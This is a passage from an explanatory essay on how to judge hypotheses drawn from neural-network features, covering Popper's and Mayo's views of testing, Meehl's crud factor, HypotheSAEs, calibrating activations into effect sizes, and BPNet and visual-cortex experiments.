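An invented example shows how they conflict. Two rival hypotheses each give the evidence a probability of 90%. Before the evidence is seen, the safer one has a probability of 30% and the bolder one 10%. If both are false, the evidence has a probability of 20%. The evidence then has a probability of 30% if the safer hypothesis is false and 43% if the bolder one is false. The second figure is higher because the safer hypothesis may still be true, which would make the evidence likely. By the first condition, the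 safer hypothesis must therefore be better corroborated. The same happens with every such pair, so boldness never helps. Popper's formula for corroboration, a relative of his severity formula, also has this defect.

Sprenger's second result concerns padding a theory with irrelevant claims. The wave theory of light implies that light passing through two slits will make a pattern of bright and dark bands. Sprenger adds the claim that the chicken came before the egg. The padded theory is more informative than the wave theory alone and implies the same pattern, but nobody has tested the added claim. Sprenger proves that if irrelevant evidence doesn't change the score from a formula of this type, and irrelevant additions never raise it, then the formula can't reward informativeness either. Popper's severity formula gives both theories the same score, because the addition changes neither of the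 two probabilities in the formula.

Sprenger suggests that scientists might still assess corroboration by comparing a hypothesis with its best individual rival instead of with all the alternatives lumped together, but he leaves the details to later work. A modest practical lesson for anyone testing a claim from a readout is that it is better to report separately how much the claim ruled out and how it fared than to look for one number that combines them.

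### Would the test have caught the error?

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues in *Severe Testing* (2025) that data support a claim only if the claim agrees with them and would, with high probability, have agreed less well with them if it were false. The padded theory of light fails this requirement because, if the egg came first, the combined claim would be false but the bands would still appear.

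Popper's formula compares the result with what people expected, averaged over everything that might be true, including the hypothesis itself. Mayo asks what the test would have shown if the claim were wrong, and her probability describes the whole procedure, including how the researchers chose what to report. In her statistical examples, she calculates this probability for the false value that would be hardest to detect, rather than averaging over all false values.

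The two approaches can disagree about the invented leaf study, in which a feature labelled "densely packed pores" led to a prediction about drought. Suppose the researcher now makes the causal claim that dense pores kill trees by letting out too much water, and predicts that the trees that die will average 20 to 40 more pores per square millimetre than the survivors. A botanist assigns a probability of 2% to this claim and another 2% to a rival explanation, that thin soil both crowds the pores and kills the trees. The predicted result is 95% likely under either explanation, but only 1.25% likely if neither is true. Its overall probability given background knowledge is therefore 5%, so if it occurs, the causal claim scores 0.90 on Popper's formula.

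But the soil explanation also scores 0.90. If soil is the real cause, the causal claim about pores is false but still has a 95% chance of passing. Although the prediction was surprising, the test was unlikely to reveal the most obvious way the claim could be wrong. A severe test would have to compare trees growing in the same soil.

Trying many versions of a prediction and reporting only the one that succeeds can also make a surprising result worthless. Mayo says this kind of selection is the most common reason results fail to replicate. Popper would also have rejected such a result, because he counted only genuine attempts at refutation and wanted researchers to say beforehand what would refute their theories. His formula can account for the problem only if someone includes the search for a successful version in the background knowledge.

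Mayo's requirement has its own difficulty because somebody has to think of the ways a claim could be false. In a statistical model, these are the other possible values of a quantity, and the calculation is only as good as the model. A claim suggested by a network trained on hospital data could be false because of any peculiarity in how the hospital chose its patients or handled their samples, and nobody has a complete list of those peculiarities.

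### One label, three wordings

The table lists three predictions about a new group of patients and controls, all based on the label "fragment length" from the Alzheimer's study. The probabilities are invented. The last column gives each prediction's chance of coming true if the disease makes no difference to fragment length.

| Claim | What counts as success | P(e given h and b) | P(e given b) | Popper's score | Chance of success if false |
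|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment length matters in Alzheimer's disease | Any of the 2,478 measurements differs in either direction, with p below 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Patients have more short fragments in one named region | A larger share of fragments under 150 base pairs in patients | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Their share of short fragments there is larger by a stated amount | A share 2 to 4 percentage points larger in patients | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

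The vague wording does badly by either standard. Success is nearly certain whether or not the disease affects fragments, so a study that reported success would have tested almost nothing. The label can still be useful. Popper thought that nearly all scientific theories began as untestable myths, and that such ideas could anticipate later science in important ways. He objected only when people claimed that observations supported an idea that no observation could have contradicted.

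The precise wording does well by Popper's standard, but how well it does by Mayo's depends on which error we want to rule out. A success would be good evidence that the difference isn't a fluke of sampling. It would be weaker evidence that the true difference lies between 2 and 4 points, because a true difference just outside that range would often produce a result inside it. And if the clinics had handled the patients' blood differently from the controls', the prediction could succeed without the disease affecting the fragments. Narrowing the range to between 2.9 and 3.1 points would raise Popper's score if the study were large enough to keep the first probability high, but it wouldn't rule out a handling difference that happened to produce a 3-point gap.

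## Why does a significant difference in the predicted direction show so little?

The prediction that patients have more short DNA fragments had a 50% chance of coming true even if the disease made no difference. Requiring a p-value below 0.05 lowers the chance of a false positive to at most 5% when there is no real difference. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, argued that this protection disappears as studies get larger, because in fields like his there is nearly always a real difference, whether or not the theory is true.

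### Meehl's argument

Meehl distinguished a theory from the statistical hypothesis a researcher derives from it. The theory might concern unconscious processes or childhood influences, while the hypothesis is only that one group will have a higher average than another. A p-value is about the hypothesis. Meehl thought every competent psychologist knew this, but that many still became confident in the theory when they saw a very small p-value.

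Meehl's main premise is that the difference between two groups is almost never exactly zero. Two groups have the same average on a trait only if everything that influences it is equal in both, or if the inequalities cancel exactly. His example uses two seemingly unrelated things, how fast schoolchildren can name colours and their fathers' religion. Religion varies with social class, and social class affects vocabulary and how hard a child tries at a school task, so average speed will differ at least slightly between denominations.

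A large enough study with reliable measurements will detect even a slight difference, so a significant result is almost guaranteed and only its direction is uncertain.

Meehl next imagines two urns, one full of psychological theories and the other full of experiments. Someone draws one of each at random and declares that the theory predicts a higher average in the experimental group. The theory has no connection with the experiment, but the declared direction will be right half the time. Small studies miss many of these differences, so the rate of significant results in the declared direction is well below one half, and it rises towards one half as studies get more powerful. Meehl expected real theories to do somewhat better, since even his grandmother's ideas about people had some truth in them. He compares such a success to a weather theory's correct prediction of rain on 17 April in a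 place where it rains on half the days in April.

Physicists usually predict a value or the shape of a curve, then check whether the measurements differ from the prediction by more than the measurement error. Better instruments reduce that error, so fewer results agree with the prediction. More precise measurement therefore makes the test harder for a physical theory to pass and easier for a psychological one, which is the paradox in Meehl's title.

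The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In this example, the true correlation between two variables is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5 and is unrelated to either theory. The first theory passes if the observed correlation is significantly above zero in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The second passes if the observed correlation is within about two standard errors of 0.10.

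| People in the study | Chance of passing for "the correlation is positive" | Chance of passing for "the correlation is 0.10" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 4% |

With 100 people, a test of the exact prediction is no harder to pass than a test of the vague one, but with 10,000 it is about twelve times harder. A theory that correctly predicted 0.10 would still pass the harder test about 95% of the time.

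### The Minnesota students and the crud factor

Meehl's evidence came from a survey of more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, which he was analysing with his colleague David Lykken. They compared 45 variables, including birth order, religious preference, choice of college and interest in woodworking, and 91% of the possible pairs were significantly related. The exceptions mostly involved a few variables that were unreliable or badly grouped.

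Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, gives a fuller account with slightly different figures (57,000 students, with 92% of 990 pairs of variables significantly related). If none of the variables had been related, about 50 pairs would have been significant at the 5% level, but more than 900 were. For example, 83% of Baptists enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of Lutherans, and students without siblings were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist. In another dataset, with about 25,000 people of each sex, men and women differed significantly on 507 of the 550 items in a personality questionnaire, including one on whether Lincoln was greater than Washington.

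Meehl calls these background correlations the *crud factor*. Most would appear again in another large sample, because they aren't sampling errors. Each has real causes, but they are usually too numerous and tangled to trace. Meehl could think of several plausible explanations for some of the Minnesota findings, but others baffled him. He offers the survey as an amusing illustration, not as proof that everything is correlated. That seems right, since the data cover only teenagers in one state.

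Suppose that among 10,000 people, a feature's activation has a correlation of 0.05 with a diagnosis. The standard error is about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so the correlation is about five standard errors from zero and the p-value is below one in a million. The p-value would be the same whether a researcher had predicted the correlation because the disease breaks up DNA, because the patients are older than the controls, or by tossing a coin. Despite the small p-value, the correlation accounts for only a quarter of 1% of the variation (0.05² = 0.0025). If half the people are patients, it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.53.

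Small studies have the same problem when the background correlations are stronger. Meehl works out a case with an average correlation of 0.30 between variables and 37 people in each group, which was typical of the journals he looked at. A study of two randomly chosen variables would then have a 64% chance of a significant result, and a 32% chance of one in a randomly chosen direction. A worthless theory would therefore succeed about one time in three, while most readers would assume one in twenty. The real rate is probably higher, because researchers don't choose directions at random. They know desirable traits tend to go together, so common sense often gives them the right direction when the theory doesn't.

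### Is the null hypothesis really always false?

Critics soon disputed Meehl's premises. *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (Meehl, 1978) cites criticism by Keuth (1973) and Oakes (1975) and a rebuttal by Swoyer and Monson (1975). Meehl also answers several objections in his own papers.

One objection is that Meehl gets the one half by treating positive and negative differences as equally likely merely because he has no reason to favour either. Meehl replied in 1967 that he had assumed nothing about how the true differences are distributed. The one half comes from randomly choosing which group to call "experimental". This reply works for the urns, but it makes one half a benchmark for worthless theories, not an estimate of how often psychologists' predictions succeed.

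Another objection is that nobody can define the population of all theories and experiments, so it makes no sense to talk about drawing from it. Meehl replied in 1990 that a 5% significance level also refers to an imaginary series of studies that nobody can list. Anyone who uses significance tests has already accepted this kind of reasoning. His reply is a good answer to most of the psychologists he was criticising, but not to a statistician who also rejects significance tests.

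The premise that differences are never zero is weakest for randomised experiments. Assigning people to groups at random prevents social class and other background causes from producing a systematic difference between the groups. Meehl still believed that almost any treatment has some small effect. He was confident, for example, that people who hadn't eaten for ten hours would name colours at a different speed from people who had just eaten. But he accepted that some readers would want to limit the argument to observational research, and in 1990 he mostly limited it that way himself.

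The argument also doesn't require every difference to be nonzero. If one in five were exactly zero, a worthless theory tested in a very powerful study would still succeed about 41% of the time. The argument depends more on the gap between the theory and the hypothesis being tested. Meehl's counterexample is a farmer who puts potash on only some plots. If the treated plots yield more corn, the only sensible conclusion is that the potash made the difference, so the farmer can answer the question with a significance test. A finding that patients have shorter DNA fragments than controls leaves many more explanations open.

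### How large is the crud factor?

Meehl based his figure of 0.30 partly on personality and interest questionnaires, whose scales typically correlated with each other at 0.35 to 0.40. His figure is probably too high for most pairs of variables, because scales from the same questionnaire share a format and often measure overlapping traits.

Ferguson and Heene (2021), in *Providing a lower-bound estimate for psychology's 'crud factor'*, looked for correlations that no sensible theory would predict. In one large survey, they correlated 15 variables that had little relevance to aggression with self-reported delinquency. In a second survey, they correlated 14 nonsensical variables with conduct problems. Many of the correlations were significant, and some were near or above 0.10. Sampling error is unlikely to explain correlations of that size in large surveys. In a simulation in the online anthology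 *Everything Is Correlated*, with 1,000 unrelated variables and 1,000 cases, only 0.2% of the correlations were larger than 0.10. Ferguson and Heene recommend that researchers not treat effects below 0.10 as support for a hypothesis.

Orben and Lakens (2020), in *Crud (Re)Defined*, question whether anyone can prove that the crud factor exists or estimate its size. They also complain that psychologists who misunderstand it use it to dismiss results they don't like. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, for example, misunderstands the term. It reports a median correlation of 0.13 between tasks and calls this comparable to the crud factor, which it explains as the idea that correlations between 0 and 0.20 are just noise. Meehl meant almost the opposite, since crud remains as a sample grows, while noise averages out.

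There is a mathematical limit on how much crud a field can contain. *The piranha problem* (2021) proves that many variables can't all be strongly correlated with one outcome unless they are also correlated with each other. If they are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of their correlations with the outcome can't add up to more than 1. At most 11 such variables could have a correlation of 0.30 with the outcome, but up to 100 could have one of 0.10, and up to 400 could have one of 0.05. Weak crud can therefore be almost everywhere, but strong crud requires a few common causes behind most of the variables, such as social class or general health.

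A fixed cut-off of 0.10 is convenient but crude. The background differs from field to field, and a real cause can have a small effect. *The Crud Factor*, an interactive explainer that also covers brain scans, medical tests and gene data, suggests comparing a correlation with the background in its own field. For a small correlation r in a sample of n cases, the comparison is approximately

z = r / √(σ² + 1/(n − 3))

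where σ is the typical size of the background correlations. If σ is 0.05, the correlation of 0.05 in 10,000 cases gives a z of about 1, so it is entirely ordinary. The usual test sets σ to zero and gives 5. The 1/(n − 3) shrinks as the sample grows but σ doesn't, so beyond about 400 cases a larger sample mostly measures the background more precisely.

For a model with thousands of features, a researcher could estimate σ from each feature's correlation with the outcome. A feature whose correlation stood out would deserve more attention, although a confounder could still be the reason. Random assignment avoids this problem because it removes the background causes.

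### HypotheSAEs

*HypotheSAEs* is a method for turning SAE features into hypotheses about what predicts an outcome. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) applied it to text, asking which headlines get more clicks, which restaurant reviews come with high ratings, and which US congressional speeches come from Republicans.

A language model converts each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, and an SAE splits these lists into features. The SAE's training doesn't use the outcome. The researchers then fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that forces most weights to zero, adjusted so that 20 features remain. For each of these, another language model compares texts that activate the feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and writes a label. One label for the headlines was "mentions being surprised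 or shocked".

The test uses texts that played no part in these steps. A language model reads each new text and records whether each of the 20 labels applies to it. The researchers then predict the outcome from all 20 answers together and count the labels that contribute significantly. Because they are testing 20 labels at once, they require a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

This test is better than many. It doesn't use the feature's activation, so a label that described its feature badly would probably fail. Each label also has to add something to the other 19 labels, so the method gains little by finding the same thing several times.

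Of the 60 labels, 45 passed (15 in each dataset). For the three methods that Movva and colleagues used for comparison, 24, 23 and 20 passed. If none of the labels had been related to the outcomes, we would expect 60 × 0.0025, or 0.15, to pass by chance. So the associations are real and hold in new texts. Crud in the data would help all four methods, so the higher count for HypotheSAEs suggests that it is better at finding many distinct predictors.

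The number of labels that passed doesn't show that the associations are strong, because weak associations can also pass when the samples are large. The researchers tested the labels on about 4,400 pairs of headlines, 10,000 reviews and 12,000 speeches. If we ignore the adjustment for the other labels, a correlation of about 0.05 would be enough to pass with the headlines, and about 0.03 with the reviews or speeches. Both are well below the 0.10 that Ferguson and Heene suggest for surveys. The labels that passed for headlines had individual AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.58, although all 20 labels together reached 0.69. With ten times as many new texts, more of the 60 labels would probably pass, even though the labels would be no better.

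The count also doesn't show why a label predicts the outcome. The headline data are unusually good in this respect, because they come from experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed each visitor one of two headlines for the same article. Differences between readers or between stories therefore can't explain the results. But the editors wrote each headline as a whole, so a headline that mentions surprise might also tend to mention a video or be vaguer about what happened. The regression adjusts for such properties only if they are among the other 19 labels. The speech data involved no random assignment.

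Movva and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the right answer. They chose five topics and gave a Wikipedia article a positive outcome if it belonged to any of them. HypotheSAEs recovered two of the topics exactly. The other three labels were related to the right topics but too narrow or too broad, such as highways in New York State when the topic was roads in the whole Northeast. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between labels and topics was 0.58, compared with 0.48 for the best other method. This test is harder than significance because a label that is only loosely correlated with a topic scores badly. However, the outcome depended only on the five topics, and few outcomes in medicine or social science are so simple.

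Two further checks tested whether the labels add anything to earlier research. All 15 significant headline labels remained significant after adjustment for five hypotheses from a previous study. In a larger run on the speeches, 28 of 33 significant labels remained significant after adjustment for a published list of partisan phrases. The labels therefore add new predictive information, but they could still be part of the background.

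The method's creators claim little more than prediction. Their follow-up, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), describes the task as finding concepts that predict a target variable. Meehl said most of his criticism didn't apply to purely practical predictions, such as whether a certain inkblot response predicts suicide. An editor who wants more clicks can use the headline labels without knowing why they work. Meehl's criticism applies when someone treats the same result as support for an explanation, such as that readers click because surprise makes them curious.

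### Why model features are especially exposed

A network trained to predict an outcome can improve its predictions by using anything correlated with that outcome, including age, which scanner the hospital used, or how long a blood sample stood before processing. HypotheSAEs trains its SAE without the outcome, but then keeps the 20 features that predict it best. In the Alzheimer's study, Goodfire similarly chose nine features because they mattered most to the classifier. A researcher who then proposes an explanation for such a feature and predicts that it will be related to the outcome already has good reason to expect the prediction to succeed.

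Predicting the direction isn't much of a risk either. Suppose 300 features each have a true correlation of 0.05 or −0.05 with an outcome, all because of crud. A researcher selects the 20 with the strongest correlations in a sample of 10,000, notes their directions, and tests each in another 10,000 cases with the threshold of 0.0025. Each has about a 98% chance of passing in the predicted direction, so the researcher can expect 19 or 20 successes. A worthless theory succeeded at most half the time in Meehl's urns, but here it nearly always succeeds because the researcher learned the direction from the first sample.

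Meehl described the same process in psychology in 1990. He imagined researchers who ran a small pilot study of every theory, dropped the theories whose pilot results went in the wrong direction, and tested the rest in enormous samples. The surviving theories would all look well supported, even if none contained any truth. He called this a nightmare case and said nobody knew how far the real situation was from it.

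Testing on new data does expose features that looked useful only by chance, and it corrects the exaggerated effect sizes that come from picking the strongest features in a sample. If the new data come from another hospital or country, testing can also expose correlations found only in the first one. But it can't remove a background correlation that exists in both places.

Other researchers have changed how they choose features. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses SAEs trained on an outside collection of texts, so the outcome has no influence on which features exist, and formally tests the resulting concepts. This makes the p-values more trustworthy, but the hypothesis of exactly zero difference is still just as easy to reject. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts HypotheSAEs so that a researcher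 can account for other variables, such as the subject of a speech, when selecting features. This should remove some of the crud, but only the part that comes from variables the researcher included and measured well.

This problem doesn't yet affect the fragment-length results for Alzheimer's disease, because a test on 25 people can detect only large differences. In a cohort of 10,000, many of the 2,478 candidate measurements would probably differ significantly between patients and controls, including some that reflected other illnesses or how the samples were handled. The larger cohort would still be useful, because it could show whether the AUROC was closer to 0.56 or to 0.95.

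## How can activations be turned into a predicted effect size?

Large studies too easily confirm predictions about the direction of a difference, so a researcher with a promising feature would do better to predict the size of the difference. But activations have no units. In the invented leaf network, feature 212 ("densely packed pores") might average 3.5 on trees that died in past droughts and 2.0 on trees that survived, but a researcher can't check that difference of 1.5 with a microscope. To get a number that a measurement could prove wrong, researchers can calibrate the activation against real measurements, or they can change the network's input and convert the change in its output into what an assay (a laboratory measurement) would show.

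### Calibrating a feature

A thermometer with no marks on it becomes useful once someone has compared it with known temperatures. Calibrating feature 212 works in the same way:

1. Collect leaves that played no part in training the network. Photograph each leaf, count its pores under a microscope, and record the activation of feature 212 on the photograph.
2. Fit a straight line. Suppose the activation rises by 0.05 for every additional pore per square millimetre. One unit of activation then corresponds to 1/0.05, or 20 pores.
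3. Fix this slope, so that nobody can adjust it later to suit the results.
4. Convert the difference between the two groups of trees: 20 × 1.5 = 30. The prediction is that trees that die in the next drought will average 30 more pores per square millimetre than the survivors.
5. Count the pores on new trees, wait for the drought, and compare. The network plays no part in this step.

The line in step 2 predicts activation from pores. If activation is a noisy measure of the pores, fitting a line that predicts pores from activation would give a smaller predicted difference. With a correlation of 0.9, one unit of activation would correspond to about 16 pores (20 × 0.9²), and the predicted difference would fall to 24. That slope is better for guessing the pore density of a single leaf, but it is too small for comparing groups, provided that the noise is unrelated to which trees die.

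Calibration also tests the label. If pore counts and activations were only weakly correlated, "densely packed pores" would be a poor description of the feature. If the points followed a curve, the researcher would need an equation instead of a single slope. Some methods can extract one from the network. The slope is reliable only within the range of pore densities that the researcher measured. If the leaves had 100 to 300 pores per square millimetre, a prediction for a species with 500 would be a guess.

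Biologists have calibrated activations similarly. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, trained a network called BPNet to predict from a DNA sequence where four proteins bind to it in mouse stem cells. They then fitted a linear model that used the activations in BPNet's last shared layer to predict how much less accessible each stretch of DNA became when other researchers removed one of these proteins, either Oct4 or Sox2, from the cells. The linear model predicted the size of this loss on three chromosomes that the team had left out of training, and it did better than a model that used only a list of the binding sites in each stretch.

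These numerical predictions came directly from the model's internals. But the measurements already existed, so the test showed that the calibration carried over to other parts of the genome, not that it would hold in a new experiment. The activations also had no labels, so a biologist could use the linear model to predict how much accessibility would change but not to learn why.

### Changing the input

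Calibration can only convert a difference that is already in the data. To predict what a change would do, a researcher can make the change in the input first. This works best when a laboratory can make the same change in reality, as it can with DNA. In an invented example:

1. Choose an edit, such as replacing two letters in a binding site.
2. Run the network on the original sequence and on the edited one. Suppose the output is the natural logarithm of the amount of binding, and it falls from 5.0 to 4.3.
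3. Convert the change. A fall of 0.7 in the logarithm multiplies binding by e^(−0.7), or about 0.50, so the network predicts that half the binding will disappear.
4. Correct for the network's past errors. If the measured changes in earlier experiments averaged 0.8 times the predicted ones on the logarithmic scale, the expected fall is 0.56, which leaves 57% of the binding.
5. Add what the assay records regardless of binding. If 100 of the 120 signals from this site come from binding and 20 are background, the total should fall from 120 to about 77, or by 36%.
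6. Edit living cells and run the assay.

A researcher who skipped steps 4 and 5 would predict a fall of 50% and might reject a good network when the assay showed 36%.

Changing the input doesn't remove confounding. If the leaf network uses dense pores as a sign of thin soil, adding pores to a photograph will raise the predicted risk of death, even if pores don't harm real trees.

### From three errors to one range

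The predicted difference of 30 pores needs a range because the feature, the model and the calibration could each be slightly wrong. The table uses invented errors, converted into pores per square millimetre.

| Source of error | How a researcher could estimate it | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Use other SAEs and other samples of trees; the activation difference of 1.5 varies by 0.2, and 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 4 |
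| Model | Retrain the network and repeat the whole procedure | 2 |
| Calibration | Calculate the uncertainty in the slope of 20, which is about 1.3, and 1.3 × 1.5 ≈ 2 | 2 |
| All three | √(4² + 2² + 2²) | 4.9 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the researcher combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. A 95% range extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, which gives 30 ± 9.6, or roughly 20 to 40 pores. Halving the feature error, which is the largest, would narrow the range to 30 ± 6.8, while eliminating the calibration error would only narrow it to 30 ± 8.8.

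This range is for the true difference between the two groups. The difference in any one sample of trees will vary more. With 100 dead trees and 100 survivors, and a standard deviation of 60 pores in each group, sampling adds a standard error of about 8.5. The total becomes √(4.9² + 8.5²), or 9.8, and the range for the observed difference widens to about 11 to 49. A researcher has to say which range the prediction refers to and choose how much error to allow before counting it as a failure.

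The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If one flaw caused all three, they would add up directly to 8, and the range for the true difference would be 14 to 46. This kind of calculation leaves out errors that nobody thought to estimate. For example, photographs from the new hillsides might be brighter. The difference between the groups won't change if the extra brightness adds the same amount to every activation, but if it makes the feature respond 20% less to each pore, a slope fixed on the old photographs will be wrong for the new ones. The microscope count in step 5 of the calibration avoids that problem, which is another reason to leave the network out of the final test.

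### Binding sites in mouse stem cells

Each of the four proteins in the BPNet study recognises a short DNA sequence, called its motif. To find out how the distance between two motifs affects binding, Avsec and colleagues placed one motif in random DNA and recorded the height of the predicted binding peak, h(A). They then added a second motif at a chosen distance and recorded the new height, h(AB). The ratio h(AB)/h(A) is a predicted effect size. A ratio of 1.5, for example, would mean that the second motif increases binding by half. They repeated this over a range of distances and for different pairs of motifs.

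For the protein Nanog, the ratio rose and fell as the second motif moved away, and the effect was strongest within 35 base pairs. The team calculated a period of 10.5 base pairs, plus or minus 0.3, from scores for how much each letter of DNA contributed to predicted Nanog binding. That period is close to one turn of the DNA helix, so Nanog seems to bind best when the other motif is on the same side of the molecule. A Sox2 motif increased the predicted binding of Nanog nearby, but a Nanog motif didn't increase the predicted binding of Sox2.

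The period of 10.5 base pairs is the most precise number in the study, but the experiments on edited cells didn't test it. The team found the same period in the original binding data and in the distances between Nanog motifs in the mouse genome, and thought the network had probably learned it from the binding data. The researchers had therefore used the network to find a pattern in data they already had. This is useful because earlier methods had missed the pattern, but it isn't a successful prediction about new data.

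For the experiment, the team chose one region of the genome that contained both motifs. They changed two letters in either the Sox2 motif or the Nanog motif and measured the binding of both proteins, using three separately grown lines of cells for each edit.

| Edit | Measured Sox2 binding | Measured Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 motif broken | Lost at the motif | Almost completely lost near the edit, reduced at the Nanog motif |
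| Nanog motif broken | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif, reduced nearby |

All of these results agreed with the network's predictions. Any biologist would have expected a protein to stop binding at its own broken motif, so the interesting result is that breaking the Sox2 motif affected Nanog binding, but not the reverse. The network predicted this pattern through its output for edited sequences, not its activations, and its training data did not include the edited cells. However, the team announced no expected effect size or tolerance. They compared the predicted and measured profiles on graphs and described the agreement in words.

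The experiment also provides little evidence about spacing, because the edits broke motifs without moving them. Judging by the coordinates in the paper, the two motifs are about 120 base pairs apart, far beyond the distance at which the network predicted the strongest effect. A direct test would start with two motifs close together and insert five base pairs between them, about half a turn of the helix. Nanog binding should fall, then recover when another five or six base pairs complete the turn.

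BPNet may also be better at predicting where proteins bind than how much they bind. On the chromosomes left out of training, it located the peaks about as well as a repeat of the experiment. Its predictions of the total signal in each region had a rank correlation of only 0.62 with the measurements, compared with 0.94 between repeats. The team expected this, because the total also depends on conditions in the cell that a 1,000-letter stretch of DNA doesn't determine. A predicted effect on total binding therefore needs a wider margin of error than BPNet's accuracy at locating peaks suggests.

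The April 2026 study *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* made similar predictions for human fetal cells. Of 138 combinations of motifs, 67 had a significantly larger joint effect than the motifs' separate effects would explain. Some pairs needed an exact spacing, often around 7 or 11 base pairs between their centres, while others had a looser preference that faded beyond about 100 base pairs. For the protein p53, the best predicted arrangement had the 4-base-pair gap that biologists had already established. This prediction could easily have been wrong, so the match is good evidence for the method, though it isn't a new discovery.

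### Moving a nucleosome in yeast

Julia Zeitlinger's laboratory at the Stowers Institute, which built BPNet, has since developed a more detailed way to examine such networks, called PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution). *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Earlier methods gave each letter of DNA one score for its effect on the whole output. PISA gives it a separate score for every position in the output, so a biologist can see how far a motif's influence reaches. For example, the motif for Oct4 and Sox2 affects predicted binding over about 150 base pairs, while a Nanog motif affects it only nearby.

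The scores are changes on a natural logarithmic scale, according to the documentation of BPReveal, the software that calculates them. A score of 0.7 therefore means that a letter roughly doubles the predicted signal at that position relative to other positions. The network converts the values on this scale into shares of the total signal, so adding 0.7 at every position would not change those shares.

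PISA also helps relate a network's output to the biology. To map nucleosomes (the spools that DNA winds around), biologists digest the DNA with an enzyme and sequence the pieces that the nucleosomes protect. But the enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others, and a network trained on the results learns this bias too. McAnany and colleagues reasoned that a DNA letter that moves a nucleosome should affect both ends of the protected piece, while a letter that only attracts the enzyme should affect one end. They subtracted the scores for one end from those for the other to isolate the bias, and could then train a new network without most of it.

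In the yeast promoter *PHO5*, a nucleosome covers a binding site for the protein Pho4. A search algorithm used this network to look for up to three mutations that would uncover the site, and found a design that creates a motif for another protein about 20 base pairs away. The network predicted that the nucleosome would move to the right, and in yeast cells with these mutations it did. Of two other designs, one moved the nucleosome to the left as predicted, and the network was wrong about the other.

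These were predictions of direction and approximate location, taken from the network's output, and the team had to settle on each design before building the yeast strain. Two successes out of three are encouraging but compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9 to 99%. The first draft made the results look better. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer notes that the draft validated a single successful edit and asks whether the team had tried other designs. The published paper includes the two others. Another reviewer points out that the experiment mainly demonstrates the predictive network and the search algorithm, and PISA to a lesser extent.

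The Stowers Institute's August 2026 summary, *A clearer view of what AI learns from DNA*, says the work can help biologists move from prediction towards understanding mechanisms. McAnany and colleagues write more cautiously that PISA reveals the sequence rules a network has learned but not the proteins and processes that produce those rules in cells.

An algorithm that searches for the largest predicted effect tends to pick sequences for which the network's errors are large and in the desired direction. If the errors vary as much from design to design as the true effects do, the best-looking design will exceed the average by only about half as much as the network predicts. Before predicting the size of the effect, a researcher should shrink the estimate toward the average, or measure a few designs and use the results to recalibrate the network.

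### Images made for single neurons

The same problem applies to a 2019 experiment by Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo. They used a network to design images meant to drive neurons in monkeys' V4, an area in the middle of the brain's visual system, beyond their usual range.

The researchers first calibrated AlexNet, an image-recognition network, against the brain by building a model that used its internal activity to predict the firing rate at each recording site in V4. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses the recordings, describes the procedure. Three macaques looked at 640 grey-scale images of objects such as boats, chairs and faces on unrelated backgrounds. Electrodes recorded the firing at many V4 sites between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each image appeared, and the researchers averaged the responses over 31 to 51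 showings.

Next, the researchers used an optimisation procedure to adjust an image's pixels until the model predicted very strong firing at a chosen site. They then showed the monkeys the resulting patterns, which didn't look like photographs of anything.

This gave a numerical prediction for every image and site, computed from the network's internals before the monkeys saw the image. The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* reports that the measured responses in such experiments matched the predicted firing rates. This is stronger evidence than a match on more photographs of boats and chairs would be, because the researchers fitted the model to ordinary images and then used it far outside their range. Exceeding the usual range of firing, which was the goal, is a weaker test than matching the predicted rate, because an image could fall well short of its predicted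 rate and still produce more firing than any of the 640 originals.

This worked without anyone having to label anything. In MIT News, the team describes the models as useful whether or not anyone understands how they work. That is true if the purpose is to control neurons, but a successful prediction doesn't tell us what a site in V4 responds to. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) describes a similar problem with Centaur, a model of human decisions. Centaur sometimes predicted people's choices accurately without any information about the task, by relying on regularities in the sequence of choices.

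More recent experiments have added better controls. In mice, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (February 2026) started from the image that should excite a neuron most and synthesised other images that should excite it similarly. The controls were random alterations of the best image, kept closer to it, pixel by pixel, than any of the synthesised images. If the neurons responded to anything that resembled the best image, the controls should have excited them more than the synthesised images did. Instead, the controls produced only 55% (plus or minus 2 points) as much activity.

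The prediction here was a pattern in which certain changes to an image preserve the response and others don't. The result is very clear on average but much less clear for individual neurons. Only 37% of them responded significantly less to the controls, and only 21% did after a correction for testing many neurons. A researcher predicting the effect for one particular neuron would need a far wider range than plus or minus 2 points.

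*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) used models of neurons in V4 and V1, an earlier visual area, to find the images that excite each neuron least and most. This allows a stricter test, because the model must correctly predict both ends of a neuron's range.

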